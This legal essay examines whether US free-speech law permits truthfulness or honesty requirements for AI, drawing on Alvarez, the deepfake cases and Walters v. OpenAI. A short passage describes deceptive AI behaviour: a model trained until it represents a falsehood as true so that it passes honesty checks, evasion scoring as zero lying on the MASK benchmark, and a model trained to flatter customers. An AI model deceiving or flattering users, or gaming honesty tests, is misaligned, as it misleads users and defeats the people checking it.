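Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, preferred intermediate scrutiny, which weighs the damage a law does to speech against what it achieves and asks whether a narrower law would be enough. He read the statute as covering only deliberate lies that the speaker meant people to believe. But even on that reading, the statute applied to family conversations and boasting in bars, and he feared that prosecutors would use it selectively, for instance against a pacifist who pretended to be a war hero. He noted that most laws against lying, including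 those on fraud and perjury, have limits that this one lacked, and he suggested that Congress could add similar limits.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. He thought such lies were worthless and harmful, and noted that more than 600 Virginia residents had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor in a single year. He doubted that a list of recipients would work, because the Defense Department had said it could cover only certain top honours awarded since 2001.

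When no opinion has a majority, lower courts generally follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result, so Breyer's opinion has more influence than its two votes suggest. *Alvarez* is still the law in late 2026, and legislators have little reason to expect the Court to retreat from it, because the Court insisted in *Chiles* that exceptions to the First Amendment are few and narrow.

Less than a year after the decision, the U.S. Congress rewrote the offence in the *Stolen Valor Act of 2013*. The offence now applies only to someone who fraudulently claims a medal "with intent to obtain money, property, or other tangible benefit". Congress also limited it to specified awards, much as Breyer had suggested, and removed the word "wears" from a related ban on the unauthorised use of medals. Kenneth Governor (2013) of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, reported in *Stolen Valor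 Act of 2013 signed into law* that the House approved the bill by 390 votes to 3 and the Senate by unanimous consent. Alvarez's speech to the water board would probably be legal under the new version, because he was seeking admiration rather than a tangible benefit.

### Proposals for a duty of truth

Researchers who want AI companies to have a legal duty of truthfulness have generally proposed something narrower than a ban. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and seven co-authors, proposes penalising only the negligent falsehoods described earlier, under a standard that would rise as the technology improved. One kind of institution would rule on challenged statements, and another would certify systems as reliably truthful. Either an industry body or a government could run the scheme, but only the government version would have to satisfy the First Amendment.

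The proposal includes some protection against the political capture it warns of. Systems could still suggest unorthodox theories, and earlier rulings would not tightly bind the adjudicators who made them, so a mistaken verdict would not become official doctrine. The rules would aim to prevent egregious untruths rather than make every system agree.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are more concerned with errors that nobody notices. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that sound confident and helpful but contain factual mistakes, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do little damage, but they argue that over time many could degrade science, education and the stock of facts that people in a democracy share. They found that existing European laws impose truth-related duties only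 in particular sectors, and they propose a broader duty for companies that provide language models. As precedents, they cite the duties of scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians, and a German case that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

The proposed duty would require companies to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth, so a single wrong answer would not necessarily violate it. Companies would work out what the duty requires through open, democratic processes. Wachter described the goal as "public governance of truth" in language models (University of Oxford, 2024). An American court would probably find that phrase alarming, because the First Amendment exists partly to stop democratic majorities from deciding which statements are true enough to publish.

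### A one-sentence ban

No American court appears to have ruled on a general truthfulness requirement for AI by early December 2026. The opinions in *Alvarez* nevertheless allow a fairly confident prediction about a statute like this:

> Whoever offers an AI system to the public shall pay a civil penalty for each false statement of fact in its output.

Under a general ban, the boiler company discussed earlier would have to pay twice, once for the false claim about heat pumps that it told its chatbot to make and once for the accidental error about the town's subsidy. The developer of a general-purpose assistant would have to pay whenever the assistant got the date of a battle wrong.

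Read literally, the statute would also penalise falsehoods that users asked for. Sunstein once asked ChatGPT to write, for fun, a false advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, and the result included testimonials from imaginary customers. Sunstein was not fooled. A court would probably read the statute to exclude obvious fiction, as Kennedy assumed the Stolen Valor Act excluded plays.

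Even with that exclusion, the statute would fail Kennedy's test. It is broader than the Stolen Valor Act because it covers errors as well as lies, and on every subject instead of one. Kennedy did not accept that an interest in truthful discourse alone could justify a ban, so the state would need evidence of particular injuries. It would also have to show that milder measures, such as warnings or links to sources, would not prevent them. Choosing a fine instead of prison would not help much, because the Court requires public officials to prove knowledge or recklessness in civil libel suits, just as prosecutors must in criminal libel cases.

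Breyer's more lenient test would not save a general ban on false AI statements either. He applied it because military awards are easy to verify, and he noted that laws about false statements on philosophy, religion, history and similar subjects have often called for strict scrutiny. He also read a knowledge requirement into the Stolen Valor Act, which made it less threatening to speech. Courts commonly presume that a crime requires a guilty mind, but they have less reason to presume this about a civil penalty.

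Judging by their reasoning in 2012, all nine justices would probably have voted against the ban, including the dissenters, who would have upheld the Stolen Valor Act. The dissenters thought that false statements of fact deserve no protection for their own sake, but Alito defended the Act because it was narrow. It covered only facts that the speaker knew personally and that a court could check with near certainty, and prosecutors had to prove that the speaker knew his claim was false. The AI statute has none of those limits. On history, science and other matters of public concern, Alito thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth", even when most scholars agree, because accepted wisdom is sometimes wrong.

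### Why liability without fault suppresses true speech

The statute's most basic defect is that it penalises innocent mistakes. The Supreme Court explained the danger of doing that in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it reversed the conviction of Eleazar Smith, a Los Angeles bookseller. A city ordinance made it an offence to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, whether or not the bookseller knew what was in it.

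The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so the city could act against obscene books. The Court objected to the law's effect on lawful books. A bookseller who can be jailed for the contents of a book he has not read will sell only books he has read, so his customers will lose access to many lawful ones. The city could point out that legislatures punish sellers of contaminated food without proof of fault, but the Court replied that the Constitution does not protect the sale of food as it protects the sale of books.

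AI companies would have a similar incentive. Suppose an assistant answers questions about local subsidies correctly 98 times out of 100. If the penalty for two errors exceeds what the company earns from all 100 answers, the company will train the model to decline such questions, and users will lose the 98 correct answers too. Companies would probably restrict questions about recent, local or disputed facts first, because models make more mistakes about them.

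A developer can make its model more accurate, whereas Smith had no way to improve the books he sold. A defender of the ban could argue that the law's purpose is to encourage that improvement. But no developer can eliminate errors entirely, so even the most careful one would keep paying or start refusing questions.

The negligence standard in *Truthful AI* would reduce this pressure because a company would be liable only for errors it could feasibly have avoided. It is uncertain whether that is enough protection, because the Court in *Smith* did not decide what state of mind a law must require. Libel law offers some support for a negligence standard, since states may hold a publisher liable for negligently defaming a private person, but there the falsehood has injured someone's reputation.

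Outside libel, American courts have usually been unwilling to hold publishers liable for careless errors. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites many such decisions, including the mushroom encyclopedia case, but notes that some courts have allowed claims for negligent misrepresentation, at least about objective, verifiable facts. A negligence rule for AI would therefore have a better chance in court if it covered only facts such as drug doses or tax deadlines, rather than everything a model might discuss.

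### Adding limits one at a time

A legislature could try to repair the one-sentence ban by borrowing limits from fraud law, perjury law and the 2013 Act. Each limit would make the statute easier to defend but leave more false outputs unpunished.

If the statute covers only statements that the company knows to be false, the boiler company is no longer liable for the wrong subsidy figure. It is still liable for the claim about heat pumps, because it wrote the instruction. The knowledge requirement removes much of the chilling effect that worried the Court in *Smith*, but it would not satisfy Kennedy or Breyer, who voted against the Stolen Valor Act even though they treated it as a law against deliberate lies. Alito would be more sympathetic if the statute also covered only easily checked facts.

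A knowledge requirement would remove most of the law's effect on general-purpose assistants. The developer knows that its model makes mistakes, but usually doesn't know about a particular mistake until someone complains. Legislators could also cover recklessness, as the actual malice rule does in libel cases, but they would then have to specify what knowledge of a model's error rate would make releasing it reckless.

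The ban could be limited to material falsehoods, meaning those that could affect a decision. The boiler company would then no longer pay if its chatbot lied about the year the company was founded, unless customers cared about that. Breyer named materiality as one of the limits that might have improved the Stolen Valor Act. It would do little to satisfy Kennedy, who wanted proof that lies caused an injury. Materiality is also harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant than to a sales chatbot. A lorry driver may need to know the height of a bridge that a tourist asks about only out of curiosity, and the developer may not know which of them is asking.

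**Harm.** The state must also prove that a user relied on the falsehood and lost something as a result. The homeowner would meet this requirement if he bought a boiler because of what the chatbot told him and would otherwise have chosen a cheaper heat pump. The requirement supplies the link between speech and injury that Kennedy found missing, and it was one of Breyer's suggestions. Alito thought it would miss real damage. He asked why a dollar given to a homeless man posing as a veteran should matter more than damage to the whole system of military honours.

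Supporters of AI truthfulness rules have similar reasons to dislike a harm-based standard. *Truthful AI* rejects one because tracing a statement's effects is expensive and deceived people may never find out. Harm would be even harder to show for the careless speech that concerns Wachter and colleagues, since it is harmful mainly in the aggregate and may have no identifiable victim.

The government made much the same argument in *Alvarez*. It conceded that one false claim would not tarnish military honours but argued that many would dilute their value. Kennedy rejected this for lack of evidence, not because cumulative harm could never count. Researchers could try to show, for example, that students who use chatbots end up with more false beliefs about a subject than students who do not. But evidence about one subject would justify at most a rule about that subject.

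**Intent to gain.** After the last limit, the statute reads:

> Whoever, with intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, knowingly causes an AI system to make a materially false statement of fact shall pay a civil penalty if a user relies on the statement and suffers a loss.

All three opinions in *Alvarez* would support this version, because it describes something very close to fraud. The boiler company would still have to pay, but the campaign group that gave its chatbot the same instruction for political reasons would not. Stewart and Littau, in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, find that *Alvarez* strongly protects false political speech made with AI, so legislators would struggle to cover the group by dropping the last requirement.

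A prosecutor would stretch the tangible-benefit requirement too far by arguing that every paid chatbot meets it because its owner collects subscriptions. A developer does not attract subscribers by getting a subsidy figure wrong. The argument would be stronger against a developer that knowingly trained its model to tell customers pleasant falsehoods because flattered customers were more likely to renew.

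This final version is constitutionally safe but adds little to existing fraud and consumer protection laws. Breyer's opinion leaves room for a more useful law, because he would have accepted limits based on context as well as on gain. He mentioned laws against false reports of terrorist attacks and other catastrophes, which cover lies likely to cause serious public harm whether or not the liar profits. A state might similarly penalise anyone who knowingly deploys a chatbot to give false evacuation directions during a wildfire.

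### Whether AI deserves a different rule

The discussion so far has assumed that *Alvarez* applies to AI without adjustment, but supporters of stricter rules have several reasons to disagree.

A ban on false AI outputs would not violate anybody's conscience. Alvarez, by contrast, was a person, and Kennedy traced freedom of speech to "the inalienable rights of the person". *Truthful AI* suggests that people may care less about protecting an AI system's right to lie than a human's, and may accept harsher penalties for AI lies. Some of the social benefits that Breyer saw in human lies, such as sparing someone embarrassment, also seem less important for a machine with no embarrassing secrets of its own.

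But the justices had little sympathy for Alvarez's wish to lie, which Kennedy called "a pathetic attempt to gain respect". Kennedy's main concern was that officials would choose which falsehoods to punish. They could abuse that power just as easily when the words come from a machine, and human users would lose the information. Sunstein describes draft rules for generative AI that China's internet regulator produced in 2023. The draft barred companies from creating content that spread falsehoods, offered prohibited accounts of history or criticised the country's leaders. Sunstein thinks nothing like this is imaginable in the United States, but the example shows how easily the same rules can ban both falsehood and dissent.

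The argument from scale bears more on the state's interest. Alvarez lied to the people in one room, whereas a single AI system could produce personalised falsehoods for millions. Wachter and colleagues add that models may make knowledge more uniform as well as less accurate, presumably because so many people would receive similar answers. Evidence of this would give the state a stronger interest than it had in *Alvarez*.

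Scale also magnifies a regulator's mistakes. A rule meant to stop one company's errors from spreading could make every company repeat an error made by the government. If officials wrongly declared a medical theory false, for example, companies might remove it from millions of conversations at once, leaving few people to discover the mistake.

Counterspeech, the practice of answering false speech with true speech, is the most difficult part of *Alvarez* to apply to chatbots. Alvarez spoke at a public meeting, where reporters and colleagues could check his story. When a person asks a chatbot about a medicine, usually nobody else sees the answer, and the next user may receive a different one, so there may be no public falsehood to correct.

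Kennedy's opinion offers only partial answers. He objected that the Stolen Valor Act applied even to whispered conversations at home, so the privacy of a chat could count against a law as well as for it. When the government argued that many false claims would go unchallenged, he asked for evidence that those claims did any damage. A state regulating chatbots might use hospital records to show that people had followed false advice about drug doses, but it is hard to think of comparable records for false statements about the causes of a war.

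Users can also look for corrections themselves by searching the web or asking a different model, although they first need a reason to doubt the answer. The Oxford release mentions building fact checks and confidence scores into outputs. A company could add these voluntarily, and a court would ask why that was not enough before it allowed a ban. The weakness of counterspeech in private chats therefore supports a narrow law about dangerous, checkable facts, but gives little support to a general ban, which would still cover harmless errors and disputed subjects.

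### A law against lying itself

An honesty requirement in the strict sense would avoid one of the worst problems with the ban, because no official would have to decide what is true. A court would compare the output with what the model represents as true. If a model represented heat pumps as useless in cold weather, output making that claim would be legal even though the claim is wrong. This would answer much of Kennedy's and Alito's concern about the government deciding what is true.

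Limiting an honesty requirement to lies would not be enough to satisfy *Alvarez*, because Breyer read the Stolen Valor Act as a law against lying and still found it unconstitutional. The requirement would also need some limit based on harm, context or gain, and it would have to exclude fiction and role play, since lines written for a dishonest character are not meant to convince the user.

*Truthful AI* identifies a further weakness it calls "strategic delusion". If developers reward a system for making a false claim and also check its honesty, training may lead the system to represent the claim as true. The boiler company might train a model on its own misleading brochures until the model consistently represented heat pumps as useless below freezing. The model would pass the honesty check, and the homeowner would receive the same false answer. To hold the company responsible, the statute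 would have to make liability depend on what the company knew when it chose the brochures.

Any such law would also need a way to detect lying. One candidate is Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, which uses more than 1,000 scenarios to measure honesty separately from accuracy. But MASK does not count evasion as lying, so a model that dodged every question would have a lying rate of zero. A law that set a maximum lying rate would therefore encourage developers to make their models evasive, much as the ban on errors would encourage refusals. Regulators could reduce that incentive by also measuring how often a model gives an honest answer.

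A plaintiff could use the same method to investigate a particular answer. If the homeowner suspected that the heating adviser had lied to him, an expert could ask the underlying model about heat pumps in neutral terms, then restore the boiler company's instruction and see whether the answer changed. The expert would need the exact version of the model and would have to repeat the test many times, because answers can vary between runs. If the neutral answers contradicted one another, the test would show no stable belief and so could not show a lie.

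A federal judge would have to find the method reliable before a jury could hear this evidence, and one factor is its known error rate. MASK's verdicts differed from human labels in about one case in seven. Even a much better test could produce many false accusations if lies were rare. Suppose a model lies in 20 of 1,000 answers, and a test catches all 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the 980 honest answers. Of the 69 answers flagged, 49 would be honest. Such results might justify an investigation, but they would not prove that any one flagged answer was a lie.

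Such tests may be more useful for proving what a company knew. Scale Labs, which developed MASK with the Center for AI Safety, warns that lying systems could expose their owners to liability for misrepresentation. If a developer's own tests showed that its model often lied about prices when a seller deployed it, and the developer kept supplying it to sellers without a warning, a plaintiff would have good evidence of recklessness. The plaintiff would not need to persuade the court that a model can have a guilty mind, because the court would be considering the state of mind of the people who read the results.

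That would give developers a reason not to run the tests. A legislature could respond by requiring the tests, or by treating a deliberate failure to test as recklessness. Similarly, courts in other areas of law can already treat a person who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as having known it.

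## California's election deepfake laws: Kohls v. Bonta

American legislatures have been more willing to ban political deepfakes than AI falsehoods in general. Political deepfakes are realistic fake images or recordings of people doing or saying things they never did. In 2025 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 28 states with laws on them. Courts have ruled on several of these laws, most thoroughly in a suit over two California statutes.

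The suit arose from a video that Christopher Kohls, who publishes political satire online as "Mr Reagan", posted on 26 July 2024. It was a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and a candidate for president, in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody and noted that he had edited or digitally generated some of the sound or images. Elon Musk then shared it on his social network, X, without mentioning that it was a parody or that it had been digitally altered, and users reposted it more than 240,000 times.

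California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and on 17 September signed Assembly Bills 2839 and 2655. Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the non-profit firm that represents him. Other satirists later joined the case, as did X and the video platform Rumble.

### What the two laws required

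AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" audio or visual content about an election if they knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Content was materially deceptive if someone had intentionally made or altered it digitally and a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. The ban covered fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots or voting machines that were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such content could sue the sender for damages, even if the sender had only reposted it.

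Satirists could avoid liability by adding a statement that the material "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the statement had to be at least as large as any other text on the screen. The note on Kohls's video would not have been enough.

AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove certain election deepfakes that users reported, label others as fake, and give users a way to report them. The platforms had not made the deepfakes themselves.

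### Why AB 2839 failed

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 while the case continued. He made his decision final on 29 August 2025 in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*.

He first found that the law was content-based because it applied only to certain topics, such as candidates and ballots, and because it separated lawful from unlawful speech by whether the speech was false.

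Mendez also found viewpoint discrimination, because AB 2839 punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one. A supporter could have posted a fake video of a candidate pulling a child from a burning house, but an opponent could have been sued for posting one of the candidate running away. The law also treated speakers differently. Broadcasters, and candidates who posted fakes of themselves, could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, but most other people could not.

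California replied that the law resembled long-accepted rules against defamation and fraud. Mendez thought it went well beyond them, because it covered content that was merely likely to do damage, counted lost votes as damage, and did not require anyone to have relied on the fake. California argued that its law targeted falsehoods meant to manipulate voters, but under *Alvarez* an intent to deceive is not enough to remove free speech protection. Mendez was particularly troubled that almost anyone could sue, because people could use lawsuits to harass political opponents.

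Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. California passed the first half of that test because Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes threatened that interest. The state's examples included robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote. Its expert testified that deepfakes could confuse voters and keep some from voting.

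The state lost on the second half because it had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. Mendez listed several, including existing defamation law, state-funded public education, and a narrower law covering only falsehoods that actually intimidated voters or interfered with voting. California's expert said that fakes spread too quickly for a government to correct them. The plaintiffs' expert answered that Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, and Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, were already checking facts on a large scale. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs, mainly because the state had the burden of proof. He did not examine how often Grok was right. If courts count chatbots as a remedy for deception, states will have a stronger interest in chatbots' accuracy.

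Mendez also found the law too vague. A deepfake of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger everyone else, so whether it harms her chances depends on who sees it. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position.

### Why the label failed

California argued that satirists had little reason to object, because parody does not claim to be authentic and so fell outside the ban. But the state had argued earlier in the case that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. Mendez concluded that satirists would feel compelled to add the label to be safe.

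The state then compared the label to the notices that tell voters who paid for an advertisement, which courts review more leniently. Mendez applied strict scrutiny instead, because the law compelled speech that was not commercial. The label would have filled the screen in many videos, and he thought it would "kill the joke". He added that an undue burden is enough to defeat a required disclosure even if the disclosure is accurate and uncontroversial, so this label would probably also have failed the more lenient *Zauderer* test.

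California suggested deleting the rule on lettering size. Mendez replied that the remaining provision would require labels on jokes but not on serious fakes made to deceive voters, so it would do little to protect elections.

### Why AB 2655 fell to Section 230

At a hearing on 5 August 2025, Mendez ruled that Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's content, overrode AB 2655. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) made the ruling final. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, says Mendez found that the law treated platforms as publishers of their users' posts and replaced the platforms' judgments about content with the state's.

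California appealed the AB 2655 ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. In March 2026, the platforms and satirists defended the Section 230 ruling and argued that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. California does not appear to have appealed the decision on AB 2839. That decision protects only the people and companies who sued, so the state could in theory still enforce AB 2839 against others, though they would have a strong defence.

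### Older bans on campaign lies

Mendez's ruling was consistent with how courts had treated campaign lies before generative AI. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned billboards in Ohio accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion because he had voted for President Obama's health care law. Ohio made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make false statements about a candidate's voting record. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission, and the billboards' owner refused to display the message. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the group to challenge the law without waiting for a prosecution. The Court did not decide whether the law was constitutional, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2016.

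In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six nearby states, applied strict scrutiny and likewise struck down a Minnesota law against knowing or reckless falsehoods about ballot questions. Groups that had campaigned against extra school funding brought the challenge. The judges thought that voters and rival campaigners should answer false claims. They also objected that anyone could file a complaint, which allowed opponents to tie each other up in legal proceedings during a campaign.

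Both laws required proof of knowledge or recklessness, but courts still struck them down. Deepfake laws give officials less room than these older bans did to impose a political opinion as fact. Whether Driehaus had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion depended on a disputed reading of a long statute, whereas nobody disputes that Harris never spoke the words in Kohls's video. A general truthfulness requirement for chatbots would not limit officials in this way, because people often ask chatbots about disputed statutes.

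### Minnesota's undecided case

Minnesota also made it a crime in 2023 to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the consent of the person shown. The sharer must have known, or had good reason to know, that it was a deepfake, and must have intended to injure a candidate or influence the result. In 2024 legislators extended the period and added that a candidate who broke the law would forfeit the nomination or office.

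Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. They lost the first round on procedural grounds, which the Eighth Circuit explained on 9 February in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026). The statute covers only deepfakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. Kohls had labelled his videos as parody, so the court found that the law did not apply to them and that he had no injury to sue over. Franson had a right to sue, but she had waited sixteen months to ask for an emergency order against the law, which she had voted for.

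In their petition for a rehearing, Kohls's lawyers objected that the word "parody" appeared only in the video's title and that the statute makes no exception for labeled content (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). Satirists could reasonably worry about this, since the title can easily disappear when someone else shares the video. The court refused to rehear the case.

X brought its own suit against the Minnesota law in 2025 and tried the argument that had worked in California. Judge Laura Provinzino rejected it that December because X had not shown it was likely to break the law. The statute covers only people who share deepfakes to affect an election, and MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer admitted the company had no such aim. X's free speech claim survived, and the company amended its suit. The state has since asked Provinzino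 to dismiss the amended suit, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

Minnesota's law remains in force in late 2026, but no court has ruled that it complies with the First Amendment. If the Eighth Circuit reaches that question, its earlier decision in *281 Care Committee* will be a serious obstacle for the state.

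### Which drafting choices have fared better

Two more laws failed in 2026. Hawaii had banned the reckless distribution of deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. This wording was more even-handed than California's because it also covered flattering fakes that risked changing votes. Judge Shanlyn Park still struck the law down on 30 January, finding that it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026).

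Montana required a disclaimer on certain AI-generated political advertisements in the 60 days before an election, but did not ban deepfakes outright. The law covered advertisements intended to injure the reputation of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". In September Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violated the First Amendment and blocked Montana from enforcing it against a former legislator and his political committee, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

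| Law | What it required | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | No harmful election deepfakes; labels on satire | Blocked for the plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms must remove or label deepfakes | Blocked under Section 230; appeal pending |
| Minnesota | No deepfakes intended to affect an election | In force; free speech claims undecided |
| Hawaii Act 191 | No reckless distribution of deceptive election media | Struck down |
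| Montana | Disclaimers on certain AI-generated advertisements | Blocked for one committee and its founder |

The safest subject for such a law is probably the voting process. Mendez suggested that California could restrict demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. The Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Officials can check such statements against a published rule, and a voter who goes to the wrong polling place may be unable to vote. The law would also be safer if only candidates who suffered actual harm could sue, because it would then be closer to defamation law.

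So far, Minnesota's narrow definitions have helped the state mostly by making its law harder to challenge. Vermont's legislators may have drawn lessons from Mendez's opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), which was in their file on an election deepfake bill in January 2026.

### What carries over to chatbots

A law about chatbots could easily repeat California's mistake of favouring one viewpoint. If a state penalised false output only when it reduced trust in elections or vaccines, chatbots could still exaggerate the security of elections or the safety of vaccines, and a court would probably find the law one-sided, as Mendez found California's. Allowing every user to sue would also invite the objection that he and the Eighth Circuit raised, because politically motivated users could search for errors to sue over.

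But Mendez did not have to decide whether AI output is speech. Kohls made and posted the video, and the software supplied the voice, much as a human impressionist might have. AB 2839 imposed liability for distributing a deepfake, not for building the tool that generated it. When a chatbot composes a false answer by itself, a court would first have to decide whether that output is speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case.

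Chatbot errors also mislead voters in a different way than deepfakes do. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that the polls close at nine when they close at eight. She could miss her chance to vote, but the answer does not imitate anyone or look like a recording, so AB 2839 would not have applied. A law about voting procedures could apply, although a penalty that did not require fault would again encourage developers to make their chatbots refuse such questions.

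Minnesota's defence of its law contained an unintended AI falsehood. The state submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, an academic expert, to show that free speech could not counteract deepfakes. The declaration cited sources that ChatGPT had invented. Hancock had failed to notice, and Provinzino excluded the declaration, as the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) recounts. Nobody had intended to mislead the court, so a chatbot law with Minnesota's intent requirement would not have covered the error. The court could still act because lawyers already have a duty to check what they file.

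AB 2655's defeat is less of a warning to legislators who want to regulate chatbots. The law failed because it made platforms responsible for their users' posts, and a chatbot's answers are not posts by users.

xAI's constitutional challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nude images may show how courts treat laws aimed at companies that supply AI tools. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban in early October 2026, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The state's interest is in protecting the people pictured, whether or not the images deceive anyone, so even a final ruling would only partly show how courts would treat honesty requirements.

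## False statements about real people: defamation suits against AI companies

Defamation law makes publishers pay for some false statements, and people have begun to use it against AI companies. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports at least six such suits in the United States over two years. A plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else and that it harmed their reputation. Since 1964, the First Amendment has also required many plaintiffs to prove that the defendant was at fault, which is difficult when no employee wrote the statement.

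### The fault rules: Sullivan and Gertz

In March 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* describing police action against black students in Montgomery, Alabama. The advertisement contained several errors, such as saying that the police had arrested King seven times rather than four. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel although the advertisement did not name him, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

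In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court reversed the libel award and held that a public official cannot recover damages for a falsehood about his official conduct unless he proves actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court reasoned that mistakes are inevitable in free debate and, citing *Smith v. California*, that liability without fault can suppress true speech. It later extended the rule to public figures.

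The newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted the advertisement, but the staff who accepted it had not checked them. The Court held that the files did not prove actual malice, because a plaintiff must show what the people responsible for the publication knew. Even if a model were dishonest in the strict sense, meaning that its output contradicted what it represented as true, a court applying *Sullivan* would probably treat that internal representation much like the unread files and ask what the company's employees knew.

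*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set the rule for defamation suits by private people. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, falsely called Gertz a communist and implied that he had a criminal record. The Court let states choose a lower standard than actual malice, usually negligence, but barred liability without fault. It also barred presumed damages, which a jury awards without proof of loss, and punitive damages unless the plaintiff proved actual malice. In 1985 the Court relaxed these limits on damages for speech about purely private matters.

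| Plaintiff and subject | Fault needed to recover for proven harm | Fault needed for presumed or punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure, public matter | Actual malice | Actual malice |
| Private person, public matter | At least negligence | Actual malice |
| Private person, private matter | Usually negligence, under state law | Less than actual malice may be enough |

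The Court in *Gertz* gave private people more protection than public figures, partly because public figures can usually answer a falsehood through the press. That reasoning fits chatbots poorly, because a politician may never learn what a chatbot told a stranger about her and has no way to reach that stranger.

The Court has nevertheless left the actual malice rule in place. Masnick reported on Techdirt that in mid-2026 it declined to hear a libel suit against CNN by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who hoped to overturn *Sullivan*. Justice Clarence Thomas again criticised the rule.

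### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received accurate summaries. When he supplied a link to the complaint instead, ChatGPT answered that it could not open links. He kept trying, and it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters of embezzling its money.

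Walters, a radio host, was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and had a copy of the real complaint, found within about ninety minutes that the claim was false. He never published the claim, according to the ABA Journal. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit at the outset. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that OpenAI argued ChatGPT's output is not publication, the legal term for communicating a statement to a third party. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* recounts that the company also suggested that "probabilistic" outputs can never really be factual assertions and that its terms of use make users responsible for them. If accepted, these arguments could have ended nearly all defamation suits over chatbots. The Gwinnett County Superior Court denied the motion in January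 2024, but its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gave no reasons, so it offers little guidance.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

Cason first concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as a statement of "actual facts". ChatGPT's output had indicated that it could not read the document and that its information stopped before the lawsuit began. OpenAI also warned users generally about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information.

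She then found no evidence of fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce false statements. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a company offering a language model would have to pay for every error, however careful it was. Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, or rebutted an expert who described OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. He also counted as a public figure, because his programme attracted 1.2 million listeners in each fifteen-minute segment, so he had to prove actual malice. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains that he therefore needed evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew this particular output was probably false.

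Finally, Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, which defeated his claim for presumed damages. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

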